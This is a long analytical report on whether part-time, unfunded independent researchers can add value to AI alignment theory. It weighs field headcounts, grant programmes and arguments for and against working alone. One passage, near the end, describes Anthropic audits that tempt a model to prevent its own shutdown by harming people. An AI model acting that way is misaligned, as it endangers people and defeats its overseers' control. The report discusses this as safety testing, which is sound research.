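# Can a Part-Time Independent Researcher Add Substantial Value to Alignment Theory?

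## The question and the size of the field

AI alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful side effects. Most people who work on it run experiments on existing models. A much smaller group works on alignment theory, the conceptual and mathematical study of how to build a system that pursues the intended goals and what would be a good reason to trust it before giving it real power. Laboratories, nonprofits and universities pay some people to do this work. Others do it in the evenings and at weekends, without pay, a supervisor or colleagues. How much can a part-time independent researcher add when paid researchers already work on the same problems?

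Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that studies how idealised agents should make decisions and handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, and which concepts they would form. One of its questions is under what conditions an AI system can rewrite its own code so that the new version keeps the old version's goals. Other theoretical questions are closer to computer science. Some concern debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, and theorists want to know for which questions that holds. Even where honest argument is the best strategy for both sides, training may never reach it. The founders of Sequent, an alignment theory nonprofit launched in June 2026,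 point out that the method would then be useless.

Experimental safety research requires access to models and computing power. In work on emergent misalignment, for instance, researchers train a language model a little further on one narrow antisocial task and then look for misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. A theorist mainly needs time to produce definitions, theorems, counterexamples and arguments that some approach cannot work. OpenAI made the same distinction in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million donation to outside researchers. The company said work that depends on frontier models is hard to do outside the large laboratories, but that these laboratories have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry.

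The border between theory and experiment is not sharp. Sequent's founders want to prove "asymptotic guarantees", theorems showing that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. They do not expect to prove this for real neural networks, so they plan to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then run experiments to bring actual training closer to those assumptions. Someone with only a notebook could do the proofs.

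### Independent, unfunded, part-time

OpenAI uses "independent" to mean outside the frontier laboratories, which includes an economics professor at Yale with a large alignment grant. This report uses the term more narrowly, for someone who sets their own agenda and has no research employer. An unfunded researcher has no grant or pay for alignment work. A part-time researcher spends roughly 5 to 20 hours a week on it, alongside a job, studies or caring for someone. People conflate these three categories, but a researcher can fit any one without the other two.

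| Type of person | Independent | Unfunded | Part-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time grantee who left a job to pursue a personal agenda | yes | no | no |
| Tenured mathematician who turns all their research time to alignment without a grant for it | no | yes | no |
| Employee of an alignment nonprofit on a two-day contract | no | no | yes |
| Programmer living on savings who works on alignment all week | yes | yes | no |
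| Evening theorist with an unrelated job | yes | yes | yes |

The evening theorist is the hard case. A full-time grantee's success is weak evidence of what the evening theorist can do, since the grantee has perhaps four times the hours and has already persuaded a funder. Like the evening theorist, the tenured mathematician has no grant, but he or she has a library, graduate students and a seminar to present at.

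### Average, marginal and counterfactual impact

In a hypothetical field, ten theorists together prove 20 useful results a year, an average of two each. An eleventh person, working in the evenings, also proves two, but someone in the group would have proved one of them that year anyway, so the field ends the year with 21 results. Marginal impact is the difference made by one more unit of work, given all the work already going on. Here it is one result, half the average.

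The counterfactual impact of a single contribution is the result of the same subtraction, what happened minus what would have happened without it. One of the newcomer's theorems counts in full, while the other counts for nothing, or at most for the few months by which people had it sooner. If one of the original ten spent a month checking the newcomer's proofs and therefore lost a result of their own, the total falls back to 20 and the newcomer has added nothing.

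Both quantities depend on how many people work in the field. In a crowded field, someone else would probably have found the theorem. A nearly empty field has less duplication and easier problems left to solve, but fewer people to read the proof. A roughly accurate count of paid theorists therefore matters.

### Counting the paid theorists

The best-known count comes from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed 70 technical AI safety organisations with about 645 full-time equivalents, each equal to one full working week, even if several people share it. The total fell to 629 after a reader spotted a duplicate row, and 604 of those were at organisations still active in 2025. McAleese had estimated about 300 in 2022, and a curve fitted to the newer data gives growth of 21% a year.

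Very little of this is theory. Three active entries are labeled "agent foundations": Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. The Alignment Research Center, with four, is the only one labeled "theoretical AI safety research". Together they have 12 full-time equivalents, or 2% of the active total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was for years the main organization working on agent foundations. Its ten people would have nearly doubled the figure, but McAleese marks its technical work as closed in 2024 and lists the institute separately for advocacy.

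Twelve is surely too low, because it depends on one person's labels. Timaeus (eight people) applies a branch of pure mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, but McAleese files it under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Adding Timaeus and seven other entries that are plausibly partly theoretical, including Vincent Conitzer's multi-agent group and the one-person entry for Stephen Byrnes, brings the total to 45, about 7%. That total includes some people who don't do theory, and it leaves out theorists at organisations McAleese files under other headings, such as Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

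Readers objected to the count as a whole. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group that McAleese put at ten people, thought 18 was more accurate. The same reader argued that the list missed many academics who work on safety without saying so in their group's name, as well as a number of Chinese groups. McAleese accepted much of this and agreed that the figure really measures staff at AI safety organisations. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for earlier years, and inferred that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese said that each number was an intuitive guess made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, a method prone to such errors.

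This kind of method probably misses university mathematicians and computer scientists most often, so the figure for theory may be further off than the total. But doubling even the generous estimate for theory gives only 90.

A count of research outputs supports the same conclusion. Arb Research, a group that reviews technical AI safety every year, sorted about 700 links from the year to November 2025 by research agenda. Its nine theory agendas have 65 outputs in total, some of which may appear twice, while the single agenda of attacking current models to expose their faults has 57. The reviewers also estimate that more than 500 full-time equivalents do the routine work of adjusting current models' behaviour through training. The two sources are not fully independent, since McAleese also co-wrote the review. The reviewers say that they mostly capture work already in a form suitable for a paper,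 so half-finished theory would not show up.

McAleese's posts include no 2026 edition of the count. The closest substitute is *PSA*, a short June 2026 forum post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment. They could name only a few groups working directly on how to align a superintelligent system: the Alignment Research Center, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and "some scattered people who work at universities or independently". One commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. That estimate includes work on interpretability, tests of model behaviour and methods for supervising current systems, so the two sides disagree mostly about what counts as alignment research. Neither side gives any reason to think there are hundreds of theorists.

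A field may be small because it is neglected or because people have left it for good reasons. Another commenter on the post argued that alignment theory is in a slump because engineers built capable AI by trial and error, without the deep understanding of intelligence that theorists once expected to come first. A defender of the Alignment Research Center answered that many theorists had long expected this, and that the center designs its methods for the kind of model now in use. If the commenter is right about most research agendas, another theorist adds little even if few people work in the field.

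All these figures leave out part-time independent theorists, because McAleese started from organisations. Even if they were included, a person working ten hours a week would count as a quarter of a full-time equivalent. It would take only 48 such people to match the hours of the 12 full-time equivalents labelled as theory.

### The Alignment Project

Institutional funding for theory has grown since McAleese's count. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Fellowships and small-grant funds also support newcomers, but with much less money per project.

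UK AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, and passed the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won funding, about one in thirteen, and they came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and the programme also offered computing credits and an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with, according to its website, *The Alignment Project*. The mean grant works out at around £450,000. At the smaller end, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, announced $165,000 for one year for each of four projects.

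The fund leans towards theory but is not confined to it. UK AISI asked applicants, among other questions, which choices in designing and training a network make it more likely to be helpful and less likely to deceive. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the fund, praised its search for "provable guarantees of alignment". The winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study the economics of rules and incentives, and a Stanford team with a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. The Stanford team will also test its method at scale, which goes beyond theory in the narrow sense.

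UK AISI welcomed applications "from everyone", including people new to the subject, so a part-time theorist could in principle have applied. But reviewers scored the team's capability, and the smallest grant would suit somebody ready to leave a job better than somebody who wants eight hours a week for research.

In February 2026 both the institute and the government promised a second round for the summer, but the programme's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and points to other academic grants instead. Several members of the institute's alignment team, including its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, have joined researchers from Timaeus to found Sequent. They want to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years, which is three to seven times the 12 that McAleese's labels yield. They say no large organisation for alignment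 theory existed before. If they succeed, a part-time theorist in 2028 will be working alongside considerably more paid researchers than McAleese counted.

### What would count as substantial

The most demanding standard is to have a decisive idea, one that changes what paid theorists work on. Very few people in any field have one, paid or not, so a fair test has to measure a researcher's chance of having such an idea rather than what a typical researcher produces.

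Producing a useful result is a much lower bar. The result only has to be something that another researcher uses and would not have had otherwise, such as a counterexample that saves a funded group three months of work, a gap found in a published proof, or a lemma that somebody else builds on.

The remaining standard is to produce more value per hour, or per dollar, than a funded researcher. Ten hours a week for 48 weeks comes to 480 hours, a quarter of a full-time year, so a part-time researcher who produces a quarter as much as a full-time funded one matches them per hour. The comparison per dollar is less informative. An unfunded researcher costs funders nothing, and so beats any $165,000 project by producing anything of value, unless we also put a price on their time and that of whoever checks the work. Someone who finds one sound counterexample a year might be useful and provide more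 value per dollar than a funded researcher, but provide less per hour and come nowhere near a decisive idea.

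## The case that a lone researcher can matter

People who think a lone theorist can matter a great deal mostly have decisive ideas in mind and care less about output per hour. Two of them, John Wentworth and Wei Dai, have worked for years without an employer's agenda and recommend it to others. The case they and a few like-minded writers make has four premises:

1. Theory needs little equipment, so a theorist loses little by working outside a laboratory.
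2. Alignment theory is short of good framings, meaning ways of posing the problem that make progress possible, more than it is short of labour.
3. Organisations steer people towards work that funders will pay for or companies can use.
4. A few contributions account for most of the total value, so even a small chance of making one of them is worth a lot.

If all four premises hold, one person with the right framing and the freedom to pursue it can do more than a large team with the wrong one. But none of the premises concerns working hours, so the argument is much stronger for independent work than for part-time work.

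### Theory needs little equipment

Computing power explains much of the large laboratories' advantage in experimental work, but theorists don't need it. In a forum discussion about these laboratories, a former Microsoft employee recalled teams at Microsoft with the equivalent of about two V100s, an older Nvidia chip for training neural networks. Students can rent more than that for their own projects. The leading AI laboratories give each researcher far more, so their staff can run many small experiments as well as a few big ones.

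But besides hardware, laboratories have a lot of knowledge that outsiders cannot get, as the same person pointed out. A theorist who wants to prove something about training has to simplify it, and may leave out a detail that people inside a laboratory know is important.

Reasoning is also less useful than measurement wherever measurement is possible. One of Dai's readers gave the example of a city's population, which people can debate on a forum or settle with a census. Similarly, machine learning researchers can find out whether building a certain assumption into a network makes it learn faster by training the network instead of arguing about it. The premise holds best for questions that no experiment on current models would settle, such as whether honest argument is the best strategy in an idealised debate.

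Some critics think theorists who don't work with real networks lose touch with what can be built. One forum member thought people who avoid practical work for fear of speeding up AI development usually have useless ideas because they don't know what is implementable. Another disagreed, and thought studying agents mattered more than ever now that language models can produce so many different ones.

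Cheap equipment makes independence affordable at any number of hours a week. It does nothing to shorten the reading or the thinking.

### Framings are scarcer than labour

Wentworth studies agency, roughly the question of what makes something an agent with goals. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later. In 2021 he was working full-time on grants, made about $90,000, and wrote a guide for people who want to work the same way.

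Wentworth thinks the field suits independent researchers because nobody yet knows the right way to ask the question, let alone the answer. He compares it to optics before Newton, which the historian Thomas Kuhn described as a field where writers shared no theory and each had to start again from the foundations. An organisation can divide a problem among its staff if they all understand it in the same way. That is not possible until someone has posed the problem properly, and a person without an employer's agenda is free to try posing it differently.

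The guide tells newcomers to start by asking what the most important problems in their field are and how they are going to solve them, two questions associated with the mathematician Richard Hamming. According to Wentworth, the most common mistake is having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are, or how one's own work would remove any of them. He advises people to use whatever combination of knowledge they have that others in the field lack. His own includes systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. An idea that requires only programming, some machine learning and familiarity with the usual blogs may well have occurred to somebody already.

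This last piece of advice suits some part-time researchers rather well. Someone who works in epidemiology or contract law by day and on alignment theory in the evening keeps gaining knowledge that few full-time alignment researchers have.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds a similar view of the field. He thinks the space of possible approaches is so broad that each new person with a promising intuition is likely to set off in a whole new direction. He also calls this a reason to worry, because research partners and support staff can speed such a person up only a little. If he is right, an organisation has little to offer a visionary. But a visionary who works ten hours a week will need about four times as many years as one who works forty.

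One of Dai's readers objected, however, that many areas of research have plenty of ideas but too few people to show that one of them works, which often takes far more solitary work than writing a forum post. The same reader thought that alignment was an exception, at least at that time, and needed ideas more than papers. That may have changed. The nine theory agendas in Arb Research's review averaged about seven outputs each, which looks more like a shortage of people to follow up ideas than a shortage of ideas. Anyone who believes that all nine agendas start from the wrong concepts will conclude instead that alignment still needs new ideas more.

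Wentworth's readers raised the related worry that people can stay at the level of research agendas for too long and get little done. One of them argued that someone working alone also takes longer to develop good intuitions, because supervision makes everything easier.

Time is the larger problem for a part-time theorist. A reader who had just given notice at work planned to spend eight weeks on alignment before applying for a grant, and asked whether that would be a fair test. The reader was told that twelve to sixteen weeks would be more appropriate. Someone working ten hours a week would need 48 to 64 weeks to do the same amount of work. Wentworth wrote about alignment before leaving his job, and he recommends easing in that way. But he expects people to go full-time by the time they get a grant, if not sooner, so in his account part-time work is a step toward full-time work.

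### Organisations steer their researchers

Companies have obvious commercial reasons to direct idealistic employees towards safety work that also improves their products, according to *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a forum post about research on the inner workings of AI models.

People outside companies are under pressure too. *The Field of AI Alignment* explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, while Bob spends his on debate. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard and correctly realises that she has made no headway on it, which will not impress many funders. Over time, a field that selects people this way fills up with those who do easier work, whether or not it is the right work, though the essay allows that it might be.

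In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says he thinks almost everyone in AI safety chooses problems that let them publish a paper and appear to succeed. He thinks another billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise.

One problem with this premise is that independents also need money, and their funders have views about what is worth funding. Much of Wentworth's guide is about making plans legible, meaning easy for a grantmaker to understand and judge. He still expected funders to be tolerant. He and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who assessed grant applications, guessed that they would rank applications very differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved any money. At the time, there was enough money to support any project with some plausible route to being useful. Applicants can't count on that tolerance from UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funded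 about one in thirteen of them.

Independent researchers also write for readers who have their own preferences. The AI safety community has built its own system for training, funding and publishing research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this system may be creating new problems as it escapes those of academia. One independent researcher warned readers of Wentworth's guide that many people on the forum prefer certain problems and styles of work, so a good new idea may get little response there.

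Leaving an employer is therefore only a partial escape. The premise most favours someone who needs no funding for the work, which describes a theorist who works evenings and has an unrelated salary better than it describes Wentworth. The advantage comes from being unfunded, not from having only ten hours a week.

### Problems that funders do not recognise

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, has given the most developed reason for valuing this freedom. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow a system's release while the problem remains open. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release a system without realising that the problem is unsolved.

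On this view, solving a legible problem brings the release date forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones, so such work could be worth little or even do harm. But making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, describes illegible problems as crucially important issues that almost nobody is looking at. Dai's list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy if people are going to rely on them for safety research.

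If leaders cannot see a problem, funders probably cannot see it either. An employee who wants to work on it has to persuade a manager, and a grantee has to persuade a grantmaker, but someone who needs no money can start without persuading anyone. One of Dai's readers is trying to work out how laboratories will probably attempt alignment, how the attempt will most likely go wrong, and how to explain this clearly enough to prevent it, and thinks this is still the best use of an independent researcher's time.

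Another reader suspected that researchers neglect many of these problems for good reason. If the problems that are easiest to see are usually also the most important, Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent work. The same reader doubted that leaders would hold a system back even for an obvious problem. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If unsolved problems do not delay a release, solving them does not speed it up, and Dai's reason for thinking that legible work is harmful no longer holds. The case for working on neglected problems would still hold, since it depends only on their being important and having too few people working on them.

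Another difficulty is that unpaid outsiders can choose any problem but have a harder time reaching the people who decide. Making a problem legible requires getting the right people to understand it. One person suggested in a reply doing this by taking a job at the AI company Anthropic and explaining the problem to colleagues, which Dai called a good point. After years of trying, Dai admitted to some hopelessness about making everything on the list legible to the people who decide.

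### A few contributions account for most of the value

Most current directions in alignment research may lead nowhere, but nobody knows which until someone checks. A forum member argued to Soares that this is a reason to want more researchers, since each one raises the chance that somebody is pursuing a productive direction. If the value of research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few results make up most of the total, a newcomer's typical output matters much less than their chance of producing one of those results.

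Forum readers debated the same point in response to a post urging donors to back talented individuals rather than large nonprofits, on the model of Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's grant programme. One reader mentioned a common belief in alignment that most people do worse research alone than in an organisation. Another answered that independents and very small organisations seemed to be "where most of the best work comes from". The second reader conceded that many independents fail to make progress and that organisations get more reliable output from whoever they hire. But they said a large fraction of that output seemed harmful, the work of people who had stopped making progress on hard problems and ended up in machine learning engineering.

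Both readers could be right. If the quality of independent work varies more than that of employees' work, most independents may do worse than employees while a few do better than anyone. But the second reader offered little evidence for those few. The reader gave no counts, and the examples were Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which the reader likened to teams of three or four people. These examples are better evidence for small groups than for working alone, and they aren't evidence about part-time work.

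Even if a handful of people matter so much, Yudkowsky thinks an organisation could not get great alignment work by paying "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each. These people proved themselves in fields where it is quickly obvious which results are good, and they might do less well without that feedback. They probably would not know where the real difficulties are or be able to tell good work from bad, and the funders could not tell either. Yudkowsky has a little more hope for a credible promise to pay a lot for good work after someone has produced it, which would be open to people without credentials.

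Yudkowsky thinks the necessary abilities are rare in any group, which weakens the advantage of organisations but doesn't give amateurs one. He also concedes that highly talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, are more likely than a random person to make a core contribution.

A heavy tail in the value of ideas does not favour lone researchers, because it raises the value of a funded theorist's small chance just as much. A part-time researcher's prospects depend on how the chance of a decisive idea changes with time spent. If every hour of work is equally likely to produce one, a quarter of the hours gives roughly a quarter of the chance. If such ideas come only to people who have kept a whole problem in their heads for months, a quarter of the hours gives much less than that.

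### Commenting as a research method

Dai has also proposed taking part in online forums as a way of doing research, which looks suited to someone who has only short evenings to work. He had noticed that his best ideas, including updateless decision theory, came from participating in mailing lists and forums. Yet he felt embarrassed to admit that his work as an independent researcher consisted mostly of commenting on other people's posts. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), he gave six reasons for doing it deliberately.

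Commenting takes Dai little willpower because it feels more like play than work. This would help a lot for someone tired after a day at the office, but Dai thought this reason was the least likely to apply to other people. He wrote that he might be an extreme outlier, though practice might also make commenting easier for most people. Steven Byrnes, who took up alignment as a hobby alongside a full-time job, at first hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts.

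A person who reads a post intending to comment on it also notices what background knowledge they lack, and not wanting to ask a stupid question is a strong incentive to learn it. Noticing the gap takes minutes, even for someone working part-time, but learning the missing mathematics may take months of evenings.

Dai's third reason is that commenting keeps a researcher up to date. He had not been following work on counterfactual oracles, a proposed design for AI systems that only answer questions, but he read the latest posts on them after a contest made him want to take part. Keeping up takes everyone the same number of hours, so it takes a larger share of a part-time researcher's year. Reading the 65 theory outputs in Arb's review at three hours each would take 195 of the 480 hours.

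Arguments written in reply to one post often apply more generally, and Dai has expanded several into posts of their own. This reason holds up well for someone with few hours, since a single argument can fit into an evening. The last of the six reasons is that commenting teaches people what other researchers believe and lets them practice explaining ideas to those researchers. It also holds up well, since a theorist without colleagues has few other ways to learn this.

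The remaining reason is cross-fertilisation. Dai follows many lines of research at once, which sometimes leads him to combine partial ideas into a new one, and he says updateless decision theory came about this way. This reason is the most relevant to decisive ideas, but a lack of time also weakens it the most, because it depends on thinking deeply about many topics.

Some readers doubted the method however many hours someone spent on it. One worried that without textbooks, research reviews and structured notes, online activity can take on a "veneer of productivity" that harms real productivity. Another called the method a guilty pleasure, though a relatively useful one for somebody who would have wasted the time anyway. That defence is fair for idle time, but it doesn't apply to the ten hours a week that a part-time theorist has set aside for research.

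## The case that organisations do better

People who favour organisations doubt that many good researchers are working alone. Marius Hobbhahn, who later became chief executive of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, had done independent research alongside a PhD for about a year when he wrote *Some advice on independent research* (Hobbhahn, 2022). He wrote that good independent research takes an agenda, basic research skills, self-discipline and some way of catching one's own mistakes. Institutions often want to hire people who have all of these. People who lack them will probably not do good work alone, unless they have a mentor or are especially talented. That seems to leave very few people who should work independently.

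Hobbhahn called this a perceived paradox because he thought many people were exceptions to it. It combines a claim about the job market, that capable people get hired, with a claim about learning, that everyone else does poorly alone. The job market claim is much weaker.

### Capable people without a post

Hobbhahn lists five situations in which independent research makes sense:

- Someone with research training, such as a PhD student, takes on a side project or works alone between jobs.
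- No existing group pursues the person's agenda, but a funder finds it convincing. His main example is Wentworth.
- The person does not want a full-time job, perhaps because of family.
- Institutions have too few posts for the talented people who want them. He hoped this would be temporary.
- The person prefers independence for some other reason, such as wanting to live in a particular place.

These exceptions cover nearly all part-time theorists. Anyone who keeps an unrelated job or looks after a child fits the third exception almost by definition. Location matters too. One of Hobbhahn's readers had worked independently because they did not want to move cities and few organisations would hire remote staff.

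Research positions are still scarce. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the publication Transformer compared the programme's admission rate to Harvard's. UK AISI's Alignment Project gave no money to 41 of the teams on its shortlist, although it had already judged them partly on feasibility and capability. Many of those researchers presumably have university jobs, unlike someone who works on theory in the evenings.

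Experienced theorists now have better prospects. Resolution, the new theory nonprofit formerly called Sequent, offers pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually give, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has committed $108 million and will add $52 million if hiring goes well and Resolution needs the computing power. But its founders do not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and admit they may reduce opportunities for this group by competing for the senior researchers it depends on.

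Not having a research job is weak evidence about a theorist's ability, especially for a beginner or someone who cannot relocate. Such cases explain why a capable person might be working alone, but they are no reason to think that most people working alone are capable.

### Learning to do research alone

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher while living in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. His *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes how he supported himself with part-time work for much of that time, then had nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, the theorist who founded the Alignment Research Center. When that ended, two funds rejected his applications. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science, and months of private study did not bring him to the level of people with a master's or a PhD.

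Möhn thought his biggest strategic mistake was trying from the beginning to produce results and get hired, instead of spending the first two years or so studying machine learning. He later added that he had jumped between areas and so kept starting from scratch. By the end he had studied the basics of machine learning three times and worried about forgetting them again. Most of his projects were software and experiments, so his case is weak evidence about who can prove theorems. But forgetting is a bigger risk for anyone who studies only a few hours a week.

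Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to train independent theorists through Refine, its 2022 incubator. Refine looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking and tried to help them develop radically different agendas. *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that the organiser scored the results for its five participants as zero out of five. Two were pursuing their own ideas, though these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

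That was a very demanding target for one short programme. The participants published about 25 posts, and the organiser expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions eventually. The result is more discouraging for anyone who hopes to have a decisive idea, since these five had feedback, company and introductions to established researchers, and a part-time independent researcher usually has none of these. It is also discouraging for organisations, since Conjecture was no more successful at producing visionaries than their admirers have been at predicting who will become one.

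### What supervision provides

Hobbhahn also described how an unsupervised project typically goes. A funder approves a plausible proposal, and the researcher makes some early progress. Then the obstacles turn out to be bigger than expected, so the researcher reduces the scope. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so they narrow it to one subquestion. When the grant is nearly over, they publish an unfinished write-up, get some encouraging comments, feel dissatisfied and move on to something else.

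This is one person's impression, not based on a count of projects, but a senior colleague could have helped by saying at the start that the plan would not work, or by telling the researcher to drop it after a month. An unfunded theorist also has no grant deadline to force a write-up, so the project can go on shrinking for years.

Feedback is hard to get outside an organisation. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, even established researchers get little on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, and newcomers get almost none. Most feedback comes from asking other researchers directly, and newcomers usually don't know any.

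Colleagues also know what has already failed. One of Hobbhahn's readers first tried to do something entirely original and only later realised they had lacked the context to tell what was new or which parts would be difficult. Some of that context is in published work, but people rarely write up an approach they abandoned after three weeks.

Research taste, the ability to choose promising problems and drop poor ones without guidance, is the skill that takes longest to learn. The founders of Resolution suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think people acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, explains in *My Research Process* (2025) that taste is slow to develop because people learn from feedback, and feedback on the choice of a project arrives very slowly. If it takes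 480 hours of work to find out whether a project was worth choosing, a full-time researcher learns from four such choices a year, while someone working ten hours a week learns from one.

A mentor can shorten this considerably. *Research Taste Exercises*, by Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, suggests writing a list of research ideas and asking a respected mentor to rate each one. Carrying out the ideas would give more reliable feedback, but a researcher can collect ratings on far more of them. Nanda also warns that research taste often translates poorly from other fields, so an epidemiologist who takes up alignment theory in the evenings may bring useful knowledge and still choose the wrong problems.

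Collaborators help people finish projects. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* reports that committing to a shared project is an easy way to get motivated, because the researcher doesn't want to look stupid or lazy.

Most of this is compatible with working part-time. AI Safety Camp, an online programme, asks participants for ten hours a week and a weekly meeting, and its eleventh edition offered 27 projects. Someone on that schedule hears from collaborators after every ten hours of work, whereas a full-time employee with a weekly meeting may work forty hours before getting feedback. Hobbhahn thought joining such a programme was almost surely better than working alone, as long as its subject overlapped with the person's interests. The benefits of supervision are therefore a strong argument against working in isolation, but a fairly weak one against working part-time.

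Working in the same building as other researchers is harder to arrange part-time. The founders of Resolution think science moves fastest when very talented people talk regularly in one place. In their own work, for example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training. It does not specify what behaviour to aim for, but research on supervising AI systems might. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get six exchanges.

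This is more optimistic than Soares's view that theorists with their own visions can barely speed each other up. The founders' main evidence is their own collaboration, and they were recruiting staff and raising money when they presented it. Resolution is too new for its record to settle the matter.

### Whether alignment needs theory

Some critics think it matters little where theorists work, because researchers will solve alignment by experiment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, argued in 2023 that progress in deep learning had come almost entirely from experiments, often from crude tricks, and he expected alignment to go the same way. He was sceptical of the Alignment Research Center's mathematical programme and more so of abstract work on decision theory by MIRI "and similar independent researchers". He still thought conceptual thinking could identify methods that might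 work on superhuman systems, provided that someone then tested them on real models.

Jan Leike of Anthropic had much more evidence for a similar view by January 2026. Anthropic tests its models with an AI auditor, which puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people. A separate model judges the tested model's behaviour. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reported large improvements on these audits between May and November 2025, and said that simple interventions had been very effective. For example, adding training data and prompts aimed at one kind of misbehaviour had almost eliminated it in Anthropic's tests.

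Leike called the audits very imperfect. He wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced, and that aligning superintelligence remained unsolved. He plans to build an AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then leave aligning superintelligence to that system. If the plan works, a theorem proved by hand today has only a few years to be useful.

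The founders of Resolution object that the laboratories' methods are mostly reactive. The methods work but give little insight into when they will stop working. A theorist wants a reason to expect that a model that behaves well in training will also do so on long tasks in the outside world. More audits of today's models cannot fully provide that reason if superintelligent systems differ from them in important ways. In the discussion of *PSA*, one commenter agreed that theory without tests has a poor record, but pointed out that testing a method on a superintelligent system means building one first, which could be fatal.

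Another commenter there thought that trial and error had come before theory in every major new branch of science since the 18th century. Others offered relativity, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft as counterexamples. One of them estimated that calculated shapes had cut the radar signature of stealth aircraft by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and better materials by a factor of only about ten. This history does not help much, because nobody established which of these cases alignment resembles.

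This criticism applies most to agent foundations. Alex Altair, who leads the small research group Dovetail, admits that he finds it hard even to think of relevant experiments. In *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), he compares the subject to computer science, where someone who understands the idea of a computing machine can work out much of the theory without more data.

An anonymous reader replied that people and language models both behave somewhat like agents, and both can be studied. If a theory explains nothing about either, the reader saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems, which will probably be just as messy. The reader added that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat mathematical theory. Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure reasoning, including Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments, and noted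 that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them against the world.

The critic is right that somebody has to test a theory eventually, but it need not be the person who thought of it. An organisation with theorists and engineers can develop a theory and test it, while a part-time independent researcher has to hope that someone else will want to test theirs. The need for experiments therefore adds to the advantage of organisations, even if theory is worth doing.

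### Research that organisations keep private

In January 2023 Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety strategy, asked whether private AI research had already made independent safety research ineffective. Companies were publishing less, so outsiders might be studying outdated models or repeating safety work that an organisation had done but never released. Leventov thought that most of what outsiders could safely do was ineffective. He suggested that laboratories let some of them see private research if they agreed to keep it confidential. But he doubted that many suitable people would join, because academics want to publish and some independents, he thought, are less committed or less able.

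His concern about outdated models was mainly about interpretability. It barely applies to a result about ideal debate, which does not depend on the design of any particular model. It applies more to a theorem about what training will produce. A commenter on *PSA* pointed out in 2026 that people who make commercial models more honest are learning how to supervise AI systems, and they do not publish what they learn.

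The concern about duplication also applies to theory. When Leventov wrote, MIRI had kept its research private by default for more than four years, so an outsider could have spent many evenings on a problem that MIRI had already solved or given up on. This is less of a risk now that MIRI has closed its technical programme, and Resolution plans to publish quickly and openly by default, after checking for results that people could misuse.

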